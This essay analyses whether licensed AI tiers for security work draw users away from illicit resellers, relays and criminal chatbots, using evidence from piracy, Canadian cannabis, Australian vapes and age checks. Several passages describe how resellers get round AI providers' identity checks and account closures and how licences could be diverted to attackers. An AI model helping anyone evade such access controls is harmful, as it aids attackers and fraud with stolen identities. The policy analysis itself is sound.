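Evicting resellers from the market for ordinary AI access looks difficult because resold accounts are so cheap. By the rule above, a reseller who can break even at a tenth of the official price will keep any customer who values the official service at less than ten times the resold one. Quality matters more in exploit development, where a licensed tier competes with open-weight models and crude criminal chatbots. Some professionals might well value the licensed tier ten times as highly as those alternatives.

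Even a free licence would leave illicit sellers with some customers, however, because attackers can't switch to licensed access. In the cannabis model, every buyer can switch to the legal supply, and dealers close because they have no customers left. An illicit AI seller who loses every honest customer can still serve attackers, unless the business needs more customers than that to survive.

### Why attackers may pay more

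The illicit market may need its honest customers because of *economies of scale*: the average cost of supplying each customer falls as the number of customers grows. Suppose a criminal chatbot costs $2,000 a month to run, however many people use it. With 200 customers, the seller must collect an average of $10 from each. If the honest customers, who make up 54 per cent of the total, leave, the remaining 92 must pay almost $22 each or the service closes. The honest customers had been paying most of the fixed costs, so their departure makes *e* positive.

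Relays don't seem to have large fixed costs. Of the 17 resale services that Zhang and colleagues identified, 11 ran on freely available software, mainly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI, which manage accounts and route requests. Individuals without a transparent identity operated 15 of the 17. If one person can set up a relay with free software, it can probably survive on few customers. Economies of scale probably matter more to sellers who train their own models or steal accounts in bulk.

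Sellers may take a long time to leave even where fixed costs are high. In the model of Auriol and colleagues, a dealer can't recover the cost of setting up a network by closing it. An established dealer therefore stays as long as each sale covers its own cost, although the set-up cost deters new dealers.

Prices could also rise if the customers who leave are the ones who shopped around. Dealers who can tell their customers apart charge more to those with few alternatives, who may include attackers. In the cannabis model, prices fall instead, because the keenest users switch to the better legal product and dealers have to attract less keen buyers. Which pattern applies to AI depends on whether the honest users who take licences were the most or the least sensitive to price, and the answer could differ between relays and criminal chatbots.

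The remaining influence is *search costs*, the time, money and risk that go into finding a seller. If most customers leave, the remaining buyers may have fewer sellers to choose from and fewer people to warn them about bad ones. Fraud already adds to search costs. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found a notable increase in scams after January 2026, most of them fake offers of resold Claude access.

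Higher search costs have mixed effects on buyers, though. In the drug market that Galenianos and colleagues modelled, buyers learn the quality of a purchase only after paying, so a seller can either cheat a new customer or supply good drugs and hope that the customer returns. Cheating is common. When the US Drug Enforcement Administration bought heroin undercover, about 10 per cent of small deals contained almost no heroin, yet these cost nearly as much on average as the others ($53 against $57, in 1983 dollars).

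When searching becomes harder in this model, buyers are less willing to leave a seller they know. Keeping a customer is then worth more, and average quality rises. But some buyers may give up because searching is too hard, so overall use could rise or fall.

In the same model, losing customers does not by itself make *e* positive. If buyers or sellers leave, those who remain trade on the same terms as before, so *e* is zero. Galenianos and colleagues regard this as a convenient feature of their assumptions rather than a fundamental result, and expect it would change if buyers met sellers in a different way.

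An *e* of 0.3 therefore looks optimistic. With an elasticity of −0.5, the full price would have to rise by about 32 per cent to drive away 162 of the 1,000 attackers. A rise that large is conceivable for a chatbot with high running costs, but hard to believe for a relay that one person runs on free software.

### What evidence must supply

The break-even rate of diversion shows how much each unknown matters. Each row below changes one number in the worked example and keeps the others:

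| Change to the example | Break-even diversion |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64% |
| 2,000 newcomers instead of 20,000 | 2.2% |
| 90% of benign users switch instead of 60% | 0.86% |
| 2% of illicit users are malicious instead of 10% | 0.14% |
| *e* is 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 0.21% |
| Each diverted licence does five times the harm of ordinary illicit access | 0.13% |

If few of the illicit users are attackers, shrinking the illicit market drives few attackers away, while each diverted licence does as much harm as before. The case for licensing as a way to reduce malicious use is therefore weak when most illicit users only want a lower price, even though licensing could draw most of them out of the market.

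Developers know how many licences they have issued, but they also need to know how many holders previously used illicit suppliers and how many used nothing. They could ask applicants, but those who used illicit suppliers would have a reason to hide it. The cases of diversion that a developer catches give only a minimum, and the count should separate accounts borrowed by honest users from those that reach attackers. Someone also has to estimate how much more damage an attacker can do with a diverted licence than with the tools already on sale.

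The hardest quantity to measure is *e*. Measuring it requires data on illicit prices, the number of sellers and some measure of malicious use, before and after a licensed tier opens, along with a comparison market that the tier didn't affect. Without that comparison, a price change caused by a better model or a wave of account closures at the same time could be mistaken for an effect of licensing.

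## When buyers move from illegal to legal suppliers

The worked example assumed that 60 per cent of the honest people in the illicit market would switch to a licence. Nobody seems to have measured that share for AI, but other markets offer evidence about what makes buyers switch. Online piracy is the closest match, because films, music and AI access all cost little to supply to one more customer. The Canadian cannabis market is less similar, but it shows how far a legal supply can displace an illegal one and how much total use can grow in the process.

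### When a legal shop loses its stock

In 2007 the American television network NBC disagreed with Apple over pricing, and on 1 December its programmes disappeared from the iTunes store. NBC had reportedly supplied 40 per cent of the store's video. *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2010) used the programmes' disappearance to measure how many people turn to piracy when they can no longer buy a programme online.

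They counted daily downloads of older episodes through Mininova, then the most popular site for finding files on BitTorrent, a network whose users download files from one another. Piracy might have risen that December anyway, so they compared the change for NBC with the change for ABC, CBS and Fox, which had stayed on iTunes. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, attributes to the event only the part of the change that the comparison group doesn't share. It works if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Piracy of NBC's shows had closely tracked piracy of the other networks' shows in the two weeks before the removal.

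In the two weeks afterwards, piracy of NBC programmes rose 11.4 per cent more than piracy of the others (95 per cent confidence interval 3.4 to 19.4). There was no such rise in the same weeks of 2008, when nothing changed at iTunes.

So some people had been paying for episodes they could have had free. Danaher and colleagues suggest several reasons: BitTorrent takes some learning, people feel guilty about piracy, and pirates may fear getting caught or find the files less convenient. A legal supplier can therefore charge more than an illegal one if the illegal one is enough trouble to use.

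The increase came to about 48,000 extra pirated downloads a day, roughly twice the 23,000 episodes a day that NBC had been selling on iTunes. If each pirated episode had brought its own effort or guilt, former customers should have watched less than before. Danaher and colleagues think the main obstacle was getting started, which people face only once. After that, another episode brings almost no trouble or expense, so they download more than they used to buy. The estimate is too imprecise to settle this, since the true increase could have been smaller than the lost sales.

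Customers may be easier to lose than to win back. When NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, piracy of its programmes fell by 7.7 per cent relative to the other networks. That was smaller than the rise when NBC left, and it could be due to chance, since the new television season began at the same time and made the data noisy. A security tester who has spent a weekend setting up an open-weight model that doesn't refuse is in much the same position as a viewer who has learned to use BitTorrent. Licensed access offered a month later has to be better than the tool the tester already has working.

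People who could no longer buy NBC's programmes on iTunes did not turn to the network's DVD box sets, whose sales ranking on Amazon stayed level with that of other networks' sets. They wanted a download, and DVDs of the same programmes weren't a close enough substitute. A scanning service that returns only suggested patches may likewise fail to attract a tester who wants to direct the model.

The supply of pirated files also grew after the removal. On Mininova, 147 NBC episodes appeared that had not been there before, including whole seasons of *Xena: Warrior Princess*, while no new episodes from the other networks did. BitTorrent needs enough people sharing a file to keep it available, and the former iTunes customers probably provided the additional sharers. When honest customers leave a market like this, they reduce its supply, which is a reason to expect a positive *e* in the model. AI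 relays don't depend on their customers for supply.

### When a legal service gains stock

ABC provided a test of the opposite change on 6 July 2009, when it put nine of its series on Hulu, a free streaming site with short advertisements. Hulu already had an audience for Fox and NBC programmes, so ABC's arrival changed little else besides what viewers could watch there. *Understanding Media Markets in the Digital Age* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2015) compared piracy of those nine series with piracy of 62 others whose availability on Hulu stayed the same.

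Over the summer, downloads fell by about 41 per cent for the ABC series and 23 per cent for the others. After adjusting for differences between episodes, the team estimated that Hulu cut piracy of the ABC series by about 18 per cent. The result is uncertain because only nine series were affected (p = 0.13 over eight weeks, and just under 0.1 over shorter periods). There was almost no difference between the groups over the same dates in 2008, which makes coincidence less likely.

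By this estimate, more than four-fifths of the piracy continued even though Hulu was free and required no download. Hulu offered only the five latest episodes of each series, and some pirates may have disliked the advertisements or kept pirating out of habit. The study covers a few weeks, and more pirates might have switched later.

Evidence from music covers a longer period and a larger catalogue. In *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015) studied Spotify, which then had 60 million users. A quarter of them paid $10 a month and the rest listened to advertisements. Because Spotify grew at different speeds in different countries, they compared 21 countries week by week between April and December 2013, allowing for each country's usual level of piracy and for anything that affected all of them in the same week. For every 47 additional streams, people pirated one fewer track.

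This effect may be stronger than it sounds, because a stream is a single play, while someone who downloads a track can play it for years. Forty-seven plays could easily be all the listening that a pirated copy would have provided.

Spotify also took business from legal shops. In the same data, 43 additional streams displaced one paid download, but this result disappeared when Aguiar and Waldfogel excluded the United States. They preferred the estimate from a longer run of American data, which was one lost sale for every 137 additional streams. A new legal service can therefore attract many customers without drawing most of them from illegal suppliers.

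In the analysis of individual artists, those who were streamed more in a given week were also pirated more, which is the opposite of what the country comparison found. Aguiar and Waldfogel give more weight to the country comparison, because a popular song attracts both people who stream and people who pirate. The weakness of the country comparison is that it assumes Spotify grew for reasons unrelated to people's interest in music. A 2018 version of the study, which covers streaming services more broadly, still found that they displaced piracy.

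Television viewers have not moved to legal suppliers to the extent that music listeners have. In 2023 the average internet user in the European Union made 5.1 visits a month to pirate sites for television and 0.6 for music (Bornas Cayuela, 2026, *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*). One music subscription covers most of what a listener wants, whereas television series are spread across rival services. Margaret Samahita, an economist at University College Dublin, told RTÉ that this fragmentation, rising costs and a low perceived risk help explain why piracy persists in Ireland. Television and music differ in other ways too, so the gap only suggests that fragmentation sustains piracy.

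Visits to pirate sites of all kinds fell from 10.2 a month in 2023 to 9.2 in the latest European figures, and MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights report* gives a worldwide fall of 14.2 per cent in 2025. The people who stopped visiting may not all have switched to legal services. Some people now pay for illegal television subscriptions, and the European data count only their visits to the sites where they sign up, not what they watch afterwards.

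### Making the illegal supplier harder to use

Disrupting illegal suppliers also helps their legal competitors. In 2009 France passed the HADOPI law, which gave people caught sharing music two warnings before they risked a fine or the loss of their internet connection for up to a month. Danaher and colleagues compared French iTunes sales with those in five other European countries where sales had previously followed the same trend. Once the law was widely known in France, iTunes sales there were 22 to 25 per cent higher than the comparison predicted. The increase was larger for the most pirated kinds of music, as we would expect if the law caused it.

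The American authorities took a different approach in January 2012, when they shut down Megaupload, a file-storage site full of pirated films and the thirteenth most visited site on the internet. Every country lost the site on the same day, so the researchers had no unaffected country for comparison and checked whether film sales did better in countries where more people had used it. Sales did do better there, and the researchers estimated that the shutdown raised digital film revenue by 6 to 10 per cent, even though other pirate sites carried much of the same material.

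In both cases, the people affected by enforcement could already buy legally. Both studies measured sales, so they show that some pirates became customers but not what the others did. That hardly matters for films, but in AI, the people who move to another illicit supplier after a closure will include all the attackers.

### Cannabis in Canada

Canada opened legal sales of cannabis for non-medical use in October 2018, partly to displace the illegal trade. *Association of recreational cannabis legalization with changes in medical, illegal, and total cannabis expenditures* (2025) tracked price-adjusted household spending on cannabis from 2001 to 2023. When the legislation passed, illegal suppliers had 88.2 per cent of the market and medical suppliers had the rest. Five years after legal sales began, the whole market had grown by 75 per cent, and licensed recreational suppliers had 72.0 per cent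 of it, illegal suppliers 24.3 per cent and medical suppliers 3.7 per cent.

Those percentages are easier to interpret as amounts. If Canadians spent 100 before the change, the figures imply roughly the following:

| Supplier | Before | Five years after legal sales began |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | 88 | 43 |
| Medical | 12 | 6 |
| Licensed recreational | 0 | 126 |
| Total | 100 | 175 |

(The shares date from the law's passage and the growth from the start of sales a year later, so this is approximate.)

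Illegal spending fell by about half, which is a large effect but smaller than the drop in its share of the market, from 88 to 24 per cent, suggests. Of the 126 that went to licensed suppliers, about 51 replaced illegal or medical spending, and the larger part, 75, was growth.

The study compares spending after the change with the earlier trend, without a comparison country. If illegal sales would otherwise have kept growing, legalisation displaced more of them than the table shows and caused less of the growth. According to the study, data on illegal spending are also unreliable. A separate estimate is close to the study's. In *Transitions to legal cannabis markets*, Hammond, Hong and colleagues (2025) used surveys of 5,656 consumers to calculate that legal sources accounted for 78 per cent of spending in the year to September 2022. Their figure for legal spending was within about 2 per cent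 of recorded sales, but no such check exists for illegal spending.

Most of the growth probably didn't come from new users. In Health Canada's *Canadian Cannabis Survey 2024*, 26 per cent of people aged 16 and over had used cannabis for non-medical purposes in the past year, up from 22 per cent in 2018. That is a rise of less than a fifth, and part of it may reflect greater willingness to admit to a legal habit. Much of the remaining growth must have come from existing users each spending more. In the model of licensed AI, new users raise the risk of diversion because each new licence adds an account that someone could steal or lend, whereas heavier use of an existing licence adds none.

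Cannabis use in Canada rose early, while much of the switch to legal suppliers came later. Past-year use reached 27 per cent in 2020 and has stayed about level since. Health Canada's *Canadian Substance Use Survey* for 2025 found that daily or near-daily use was 9 per cent, much as in 2023, and that use among people aged 15 to 24 had fallen. StratCann's *Only about 5% of cannabis purchases in Canada come from irregular sources* reports that the share of users who usually bought from a legal source was only 37 per cent in 2019 and took until 2023 to reach about 72 per cent. Anyone who judged the policy in 2019, when past-year use was already 25 per cent, would have seen most of the rise in use but only about half of the eventual share of users buying legally. An AI tier less than a year old could likewise look worse than it will turn out to be.

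### Why Canadian buyers switched

Legal spending on recreational cannabis first overtook illegal spending in the third quarter of 2020, almost two years after legal sales began. According to an analysis reported by Business of Cannabis, this happened because prices fell as legal supply became plentiful, and because people bought more from licensed shops and websites during the pandemic.

Buyers themselves cite safety more often than convenience or obeying the law. In a Statistics Canada survey reported in Strategy's *More buyers turning to legal cannabis sources*, 71.7 per cent of cannabis users had bought only from legal sources. Product safety was the motive for 38 per cent, convenience for 16.9 per cent and obeying the law for 12.9 per cent. Canada had about 3,000 legal shops by then. People may well give a survey more respectable reasons than their real ones, and the number of shops grew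 while prices fell, so these figures don't show how much price, quality and convenience each contributed.

Quality can only attract buyers who know about it. Just 53 per cent of cannabis users in the Health Canada survey knew that legal products are tested for contaminants. Among Canadians in general, a third did not know how to recognise a legal shop, and 56 per cent did not know how to recognise a legal website. Buyers of AI access also have difficulty recognising which resellers' websites are legal.

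The illegal trade has shrunk slowly since then, and seven years of competition from legal shops open to every adult have not come close to eliminating it. In 2024 it added nearly $2.6 billion to Canada's economic output, compared with more than $8.3 billion from the legal industry, or about a quarter of the combined total (StratCann's *Cannabis industry's contribution to Canada's GDP continues to increase* (2025)). Sales at unlicensed shops fell 4.4 per cent in the year to March 2025 (Ganjapreneur's *Cannabis Industry Contributed $9.1B to Canada's GDP During Q1 2025* (2025)). Legal sales were still growing by about 6 per cent a year in early 2026, based on figures in The Marijuana Herald's *Legal Cannabis Sales in Canada Reach CA$482.65 Million in April* (2026).

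### Counting users or counting money

The *channelling rate*, a measure commonly used by online gambling regulators, can mean the licensed suppliers' share of users or their share of spending, and the two can differ widely. If 90 gamblers lose €50 a month each on licensed sites and 10 lose €450 each on unlicensed ones, licensed sites have 90 per cent of the players but half of the money. If the law limits deposits on licensed sites, the heaviest gamblers have the most reason to go elsewhere, and they are also the people regulators most want to protect.

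In Canada, the legal share of cannabis spending is lower than the share of users who usually buy legally. In the 2024 survey, 72 per cent of users usually relied on a legal source, 3 per cent on an illegal one and 2 per cent on shops in First Nations communities, which generally operate outside provincial licensing. (Another 15 per cent got theirs from friends or family.) Among users who named a seller, about 94 per cent named a legal one, but legal sources account for only 75 to 78 per cent of non-medical spending. The spending estimates are a year or two older, which may explain a little of the difference. Some people who usually buy legally also make illegal purchases, and heavy users may favour the cheaper source. Some respondents may not have answered truthfully.

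A developer that measures its success by the number of licence holders would make the same mistake as a gambling regulator that counts only players. Attackers may be few but use a hacking model heavily, and one of them can do more damage than hundreds of hobbyists who resell spare quota. Spending does not measure harm either, and it may be an especially poor guide in AI, because an attacker who runs an open-weight model on stolen computing time spends nothing.

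### Licensing only people who already use

Canada let every adult buy cannabis, and the market grew. A government can instead restrict the legal supply to people who already depend on the illegal one. Switzerland has done this with heroin since 1994. Its clinics prescribe the drug to people with severe, long-standing addiction for whom other treatments have failed, and patients have traditionally taken most doses there under supervision. Patients have less reason to visit a dealer, and people who have never used heroin can't enrol. Supervision also limits resale, a familiar problem with prescription opioids.

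Switzerland's wider experience is hard to interpret because the clinics were only one part of a change in drug policy. In the same period, the country expanded methadone treatment and the police closed the open drug scenes in Zurich where users and dealers had gathered. Any of these changes, or heroin going out of fashion, could explain a fall in the number of people starting heroin. Changes in the patients' own purchases are a more direct test of substitution than changes in the number of new users.

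No AI developer could copy the eligibility rule, because it would have to reserve licences for people who admit to illicit access. Supervised use is easier to imitate. When Anthropic offers its model through a code-scanning product, customers benefit from the model's capability without getting direct access to it, much as a patient leaves the clinic without the drug. But the DVD result suggests that people who want direct access may not accept the supervised version.

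### How well AI tiers meet these conditions

Most customers of the cheap relays are unlikely to switch to legal suppliers. iTunes could charge for episodes that were free elsewhere because piracy took some learning and made people uneasy. A relay takes little effort to use and may not seem illicit, so its customers have little reason to give up the discount. A licence also wouldn't give them anything they lack.

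The tiers have a better chance of attracting professionals whose work the ordinary models refuse. Quality is a strong attraction for them, at least in the higher tiers. But both companies reserve exploit development for organisations, so an independent tester who wants it is in the same position as an NBC viewer in December 2007, who had access to a legal shop that didn't sell the programme.

AI tiers compare worst with the successful cases on convenience. A Hulu viewer only had to open a website, and a Canadian adult can walk into one of 3,000 shops. An applicant for Anthropic's Red Team tier has to pass background checks and may wait two weeks or more. A tester with a deadline may set up an open-weight model in the meantime and, if the fixed-cost explanation of piracy is right, then have little reason to finish the application. Developers could avoid some of these delays by approving whole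 security teams before they need the capability, but dropping the checks would make diversion easier.

Enforcement could help if it targeted suppliers whose customers could buy legally instead. Closing a relay that serves American programmers might send some of them to the official service, as the closure of Megaupload sent some film pirates to legal shops. Customers in mainland China will look for another relay if theirs is closed, because Anthropic refuses to sell there. This kind of enforcement can't reach open-weight models at all.

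It looks possible that 60 per cent of illicit buyers on security teams at eligible organisations would switch to legal suppliers. Canada's legal cannabis suppliers took more than 70 per cent of spending within five years of legalisation, but their customers did not have to apply for access. For the illicit market as a whole, 60 per cent looks far too high.

The difference has a large effect on the model's results. Suppose that only 1,000 of the 9,000 honest users in the worked example want what a licensed tier offers, and that 60 per cent of those switch. The illicit market then loses 600 customers instead of 5,400, and with *e* still at 0.3, 18 attackers give up instead of 162. With the same 20,000 newcomers, the developer issues 20,600 licences. Malicious use rises if more than about one licence in 1,100 reaches an attacker, compared with one in 157 in the original example.

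## When licensing rules drive eligible users to unlicensed suppliers

How many honest users switch to a licensed tier depends partly on the *burden* of the licence. This is the money, effort, waiting time and privacy that an eligible person gives up to get and keep it, plus the risk that the supplier wrongly refuses them. Illicit sellers ask for much less, so a heavy burden can send eligible people to the illicit market, along with people who mean no harm but don't meet the eligibility rules, such as independent testers who want to develop exploits.

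A simple condition combines these costs. Let *V* be how much more the licensed tool is worth to a user, over a whole job, than the best alternative. Let *p* be the chance of approval, *w* the share of the job that passes before approval, and *C* the value of the money, effort and privacy that an application costs. Applying is worthwhile only if

*p* × *V* × (1 − *w*) > *C*

Suppose a tester has a four-week contract, and the licensed tool is worth $2,000 more to them than an open-weight model. With immediate access and a 90 per cent chance of approval, applying is worth $1,800. With a two-week wait and a 60 per cent chance, it is worth $600. If the paperwork and the loss of privacy feel like a $1,000 cost, the tester applies in the first case and not in the second, although the tool is the same. (A tester with regular work would also count later jobs, which makes a wait easier to accept.)

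### Vapes in Australia

From October 2021, Australian adults could legally buy nicotine vapes only with a prescription, whether from a pharmacy or by importing them for themselves, according to *New image, same tactics*, a study of industry lobbying. In a 2022–23 national survey cited by Drug Trends, an Australian drug-monitoring programme, only 13 per cent of people who vaped had obtained their nicotine products on prescription. Vapers who responded to a government consultation called the prescription process difficult, slow and inconvenient. Meanwhile, *Vaping and e-cigarettes*, a page by the national health statistics agency AIHW, reports that the share of vapers who got their vapes from tobacconists had doubled since 2019, to 40 per cent.

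The Australian government dropped the prescription requirement for most adults on 1 October 2024. Under the rules in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to accessing vapes in Australia from 1 October 2024*, an adult could buy a month's supply of lower-strength vapes from a participating pharmacy after showing identification and discussing dosage and other ways to quit with the pharmacist. Tasmania still required a prescription, and Western Australia did too from the end of that month. Since July, pharmacies had been the only shops that could legally sell vapes, with or without nicotine.

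Very few buyers went to legal suppliers. *Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner Report 2024-25* (2025) estimated that 95.7 per cent of the vape market was illicit. The estimate was based on a survey of 4,000 nicotine users in March 2025 and counted a vape as illicit if it came from outside a pharmacy, was disposable, or had a flavour other than tobacco, mint or menthol.

Pharmacists' reports to the regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), also show very low sales. TGA's *Special Access Scheme (SAS)* (2025) lists 56,728 sales without a prescription in the first nine months, peaking at 7,952 in May 2025. One official survey found that 4 per cent of adults, or roughly 800,000 people, vaped in 2022, and other surveys suggest more. The new route therefore served about 1 per cent of vapers in its busiest month. These figures exclude prescription sales, for which the regulator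 has no count.

The figures of 13 per cent and 4.3 per cent don't show that the legal share fell, because they measure different things. The earlier one counts people and covers only nicotine products. The later one covers the whole market, including nicotine-free vapes, which any shop could sell legally in 2022–23. Sellers had also stockpiled vapes before the rules changed. But the figures make it unlikely that dropping the prescription requirement brought many buyers back to legal suppliers.

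One reason is that the prescription was only part of the burden. Buyers also had to accept a product that many of them didn't want and find a pharmacist willing to sell it. The ITEC Commissioner doubts that price drives people to illicit vapes, because the products differ so much. Pharmacies sell reusable devices in plain packaging, while illicit sellers offer disposables in many flavours and don't check ages. Pharmacists also had little reason to seek vape sales. Australian Pharmacist's *Preparing for vaping reforms on 1 October* warned that selling a vape would take longer than selling most other non-prescription medicines, and the TGA requires a notification for each sale. The Pharmacy Guild of Australia, which represents pharmacy owners, objected to the change because the regulator had not approved any vapes as medicines.

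### Weak enforcement as an explanation

In September 2026 the majority on an Australian Senate committee concluded that the pharmacy-only rule for vapes had "pushed consumers towards the black market" and recommended wider legal sales, as in New Zealand. Labor and Greens senators dissented, according to Clearing the Air's *Australian Senate committee calls for wider legal vape sales* (2026). Health campaigners also disagreed. ACOSH's *Senate Report on Illicit Trade Falls Short of a Lasting Solution* argues for keeping the pharmacy route and having fewer, more compliant shops to make the law easier to enforce.

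There is good evidence that enforcement was weak. Before 2024, manufacturers could label nicotine vapes as nicotine-free, and inspectors needed a laboratory test to prove otherwise. In 2024–25 the authorities issued 1,752 fines and laid 98 charges for tobacco and vape offences combined. Fines totalled $27.6 million, less than half a per cent of the ITEC Commissioner's lowest estimate of the two illicit markets' value, though sellers lost far more through seizures.

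Tougher enforcement has since had a modest effect on illicit tobacco. After authorities closed 1,300 shops in a year, the estimated illicit market shrank for the first time in years, from 5,972 to 5,893 tonnes (HeadTopics' *Australia's Illicit Tobacco Market Shrinks After Years of Growth, Government Data Shows*). The estimate has a wide range, so the true fall could be much larger.

But tobacco also suggests that enforcement isn't the whole explanation. Many of the same agencies police both trades, and illicit cigarettes are far cheaper than taxed ones, so smokers have a stronger financial reason to buy illegally than vapers do. Yet the ITEC Commissioner put the illicit share of tobacco at 50 to 60 per cent, well below the 95.7 per cent for vapes. Smokers can buy legally from ordinary shops. The two estimates use different methods, and legal tobacco sellers were established long before pharmacies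 sold vapes, but weak enforcement alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Although the legal share is tiny, the Australian rules may have discouraged newcomers from vaping while persuading few existing vapers to buy legally. Among people aged 18 to 24, current vaping fell from 20.6 per cent in 2022–23 to 14.0 per cent in 2025 (Quit's *90% of young people have never smoked* (2026)). Total nicotine consumption, however, rose by 40 per cent between 2017 and 2025, while the illicit share of it climbed from 12 to 80 per cent, according to official estimates in AAP's *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market*. Those estimates include cigarettes, so they don't show how vaping changed.

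### Age checks for pornography

Age checks on pornography sites are quick and usually free for visitors, so the burden is mostly a loss of privacy. Louisiana introduced the first such US law in January 2023. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 states with active laws three years later, 16 of which explicitly provide for checks using government ID. All adults are eligible, so any adult who leaves for a competitor without age checks is an eligible user lost.

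Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, measured the response through Google searches. They used a *synthetic control*, which predicts what would have happened in a state without the law from the experience of states that had no such law and whose searches had previously followed a similar pattern. They also registered their hypotheses and main method in advance. These were the average changes over the three months after a law took effect, and the published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same main figures:

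| Search term | Change against prediction |
|---|---|
| Pornhub, the largest site that complied | −51% |
| XVideos, the largest site that did not | +48.1% |
| "VPN", software that can hide a user's location | +23.6% |
| "porn" | +4.3% |

The team repeated the analysis with other reasonable dates, states and methods, producing 3,200 estimates. The direction of the change held in at least 98 per cent of the estimates for the two sites and 81 per cent of those for VPNs. The exceptions all came from analyses that dated a law from when it passed instead of when it took effect.

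Pornhub had started with about three times as many searches as XVideos. On a scale where the two began at 300 and 100, Pornhub fell to 147 and XVideos rose to 148. About a third of the searches Pornhub lost therefore went to XVideos, and the combined total fell by roughly a quarter. Some of the rest may have gone to smaller sites, since these two account for only about 40 per cent of the market.

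These averages mostly measure what happens when a legal supplier leaves, because Pornhub blocked all visitors instead of checking their ages in every state studied except Louisiana and Georgia. Louisiana is a better test of the burden of an age check, because Pornhub stayed and visitors could prove they were over 18 without revealing who they were. Searches for Pornhub in Louisiana still fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale, close to the 34-point average for all the states. Even a fairly private check seems to have driven away a large share of visitors, though this is only one state.

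Promising to protect people's data may not win back those deterred by licensing rules. In a 2026 experiment with 881 participants, Cranor found that the method of age verification affected whether people went on to view R-rated romantic material, but reassurances about how their data would be used did not.

Searches are an imperfect measure of use. People can reach a site through a bookmark or by typing its address, and someone who uses a VPN may appear to be searching from another state. A person who searches for VPNs may never install one. Searches for the two sites follow their traffic closely over time (correlations of 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos), but companies that complied with the laws have reported losing at least 80 per cent of their traffic, a much larger fall than the searches show. Most importantly, Google's figures don't include users' ages, so they can't show whether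 the laws mostly kept out children, as intended, or mostly drove away eligible adults.

### Refusals and lost access in AI tiers

AI tiers have all of these burdens, and some users gain little in return. Daybreak Blue barely reduces refusals of advanced requests, so for a tester who needs help with such requests, *V* is close to zero and hardly any burden is worth accepting. This helps explain why some researchers complain about Blue's limits. Applying may still be worthwhile for ordinary defensive work.

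Higher tiers offer much more, but customers must accept closer supervision. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. That could trouble a tester who has promised a client confidentiality, although customers can refuse to let OpenAI train models on their Daybreak usage.

Approved users can also lose access through no fault of their own. In August 2026, a user wrote in the OpenAI community forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that their access to Daybreak Blue had disappeared without warning after more than a month. The user said that support staff blamed a fault affecting a limited number of people and advised applying again. The new application failed, and support then said it could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. A second user reported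 the same problem on 19 August and could no longer open old chats. A third exchanged more than 20 messages with an AI support agent without learning why the account's status had changed.

Three complaints are too few to show how often this happens, and readers of the thread can't check whether the users were eligible. OpenAI had reorganised its tiers on 10 August, so the second decision may have reflected new rules. None of the three users says they turned to an illicit supplier. But a professional who has built a tool into their work and then loses it overnight has good reason to keep an alternative ready. Support staff who cannot correct a mistake also lower *p* for everyone who reads about it.

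### What identity checks do to the illicit market

Checks can also create business for people who help others evade them. Qian argues that each control American AI companies added, from regional blocks to live identity checks, led to a trade in evading it. Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026, yet Chinese resellers kept offering its models at a small fraction of the official price. When the company closes an account, the reseller can usually replace it within hours. The trade also harms people who never use AI, because criminals can reuse stolen or purchased identities for financial fraud.

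A check doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful. Qian accepts that blocks raise the cost of access, and a higher cost will put off some attackers. If evading a check added $50 a month to the price, it would at least double the cost for a novice who now pays $20 to $50 for a criminal chatbot, but the increase would matter little to a gang that expects to steal thousands of dollars.

The cost of evading the check depends on how many people want to evade it, because specialists can spread their expenses over all their customers. Most customers of the Chinese resellers are ordinary developers, students and companies, and their spending supports a service that attackers can use too. A check that turns away many harmless people may therefore make evasion cheaper for attackers. However, Qian's evidence concerns ordinary accounts. A small tier that vets whole organisations gives specialists fewer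 potential customers, although each diverted licence would be worth more.

### How much burden a tier can impose

In the earlier model of misuse, burdensome rules matter because they reduce the number of people who take licences. With 0.5 per cent diversion, the worked example gave a net fall of 35 malicious users. Suppose a new check drives away half of the 5,400 switchers and none of the 20,000 newcomers. Only 81 attackers would then give up, instead of 162. To keep the net fall at 35, the check would have to cut diversion from 0.5 to about 0.2 per cent. If the check also put off half of the newcomers, cutting diversion to 0.36 per cent would be enough, but 10,000 fewer people, most of them presumably defenders, would have the tool.

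Eligible users who already use an unlicensed supplier are probably easier to drive away than newcomers, because they have an alternative that works. Developers won't see this loss in application counts, which omit people who give up before applying. Developers could ask security teams that never applied why they didn't, and publish how often they reverse a refusal.

How much burden users will accept depends on what the licence adds. Organisations may tolerate background checks and managed devices to get a model that rarely refuses their requests, but an individual whose licence changes almost nothing will tolerate very little.

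Delay and wrongful refusal are the best burdens to reduce first. A two-week wait can use up half of an honest tester's contract, while a patient attacker can plan around it. Attackers have more to lose than honest users if the supplier knows who they are, so a developer could keep identity checks strict while approving teams before they need access, restoring approvals that its own faults have cancelled, and letting staff correct wrong decisions.

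## When legal supply enlarges the whole market

Cutting delays and wrongful refusals would bring more people to a licensed tier, but many of them would be new to the market rather than switching from illicit suppliers. In the worked example, newcomers outnumbered switchers by almost four to one.

Legal supply can enlarge a market in four ways. It attracts new users, who want a better or safer product or no longer fear punishment. It can reduce the stigma of using the product, which also helps illegal sellers. It can make illegal goods easier to pass off as legal ones, an effect called *masking*. Finally, suppliers may spend some of the revenue from legal sales on developing a more powerful product that other people later obtain.

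The whole market can grow while the illegal trade shrinks, as with cannabis in Canada. In the case of ivory, the illegal trade may have grown along with the whole market.

### The ivory sale of 2008

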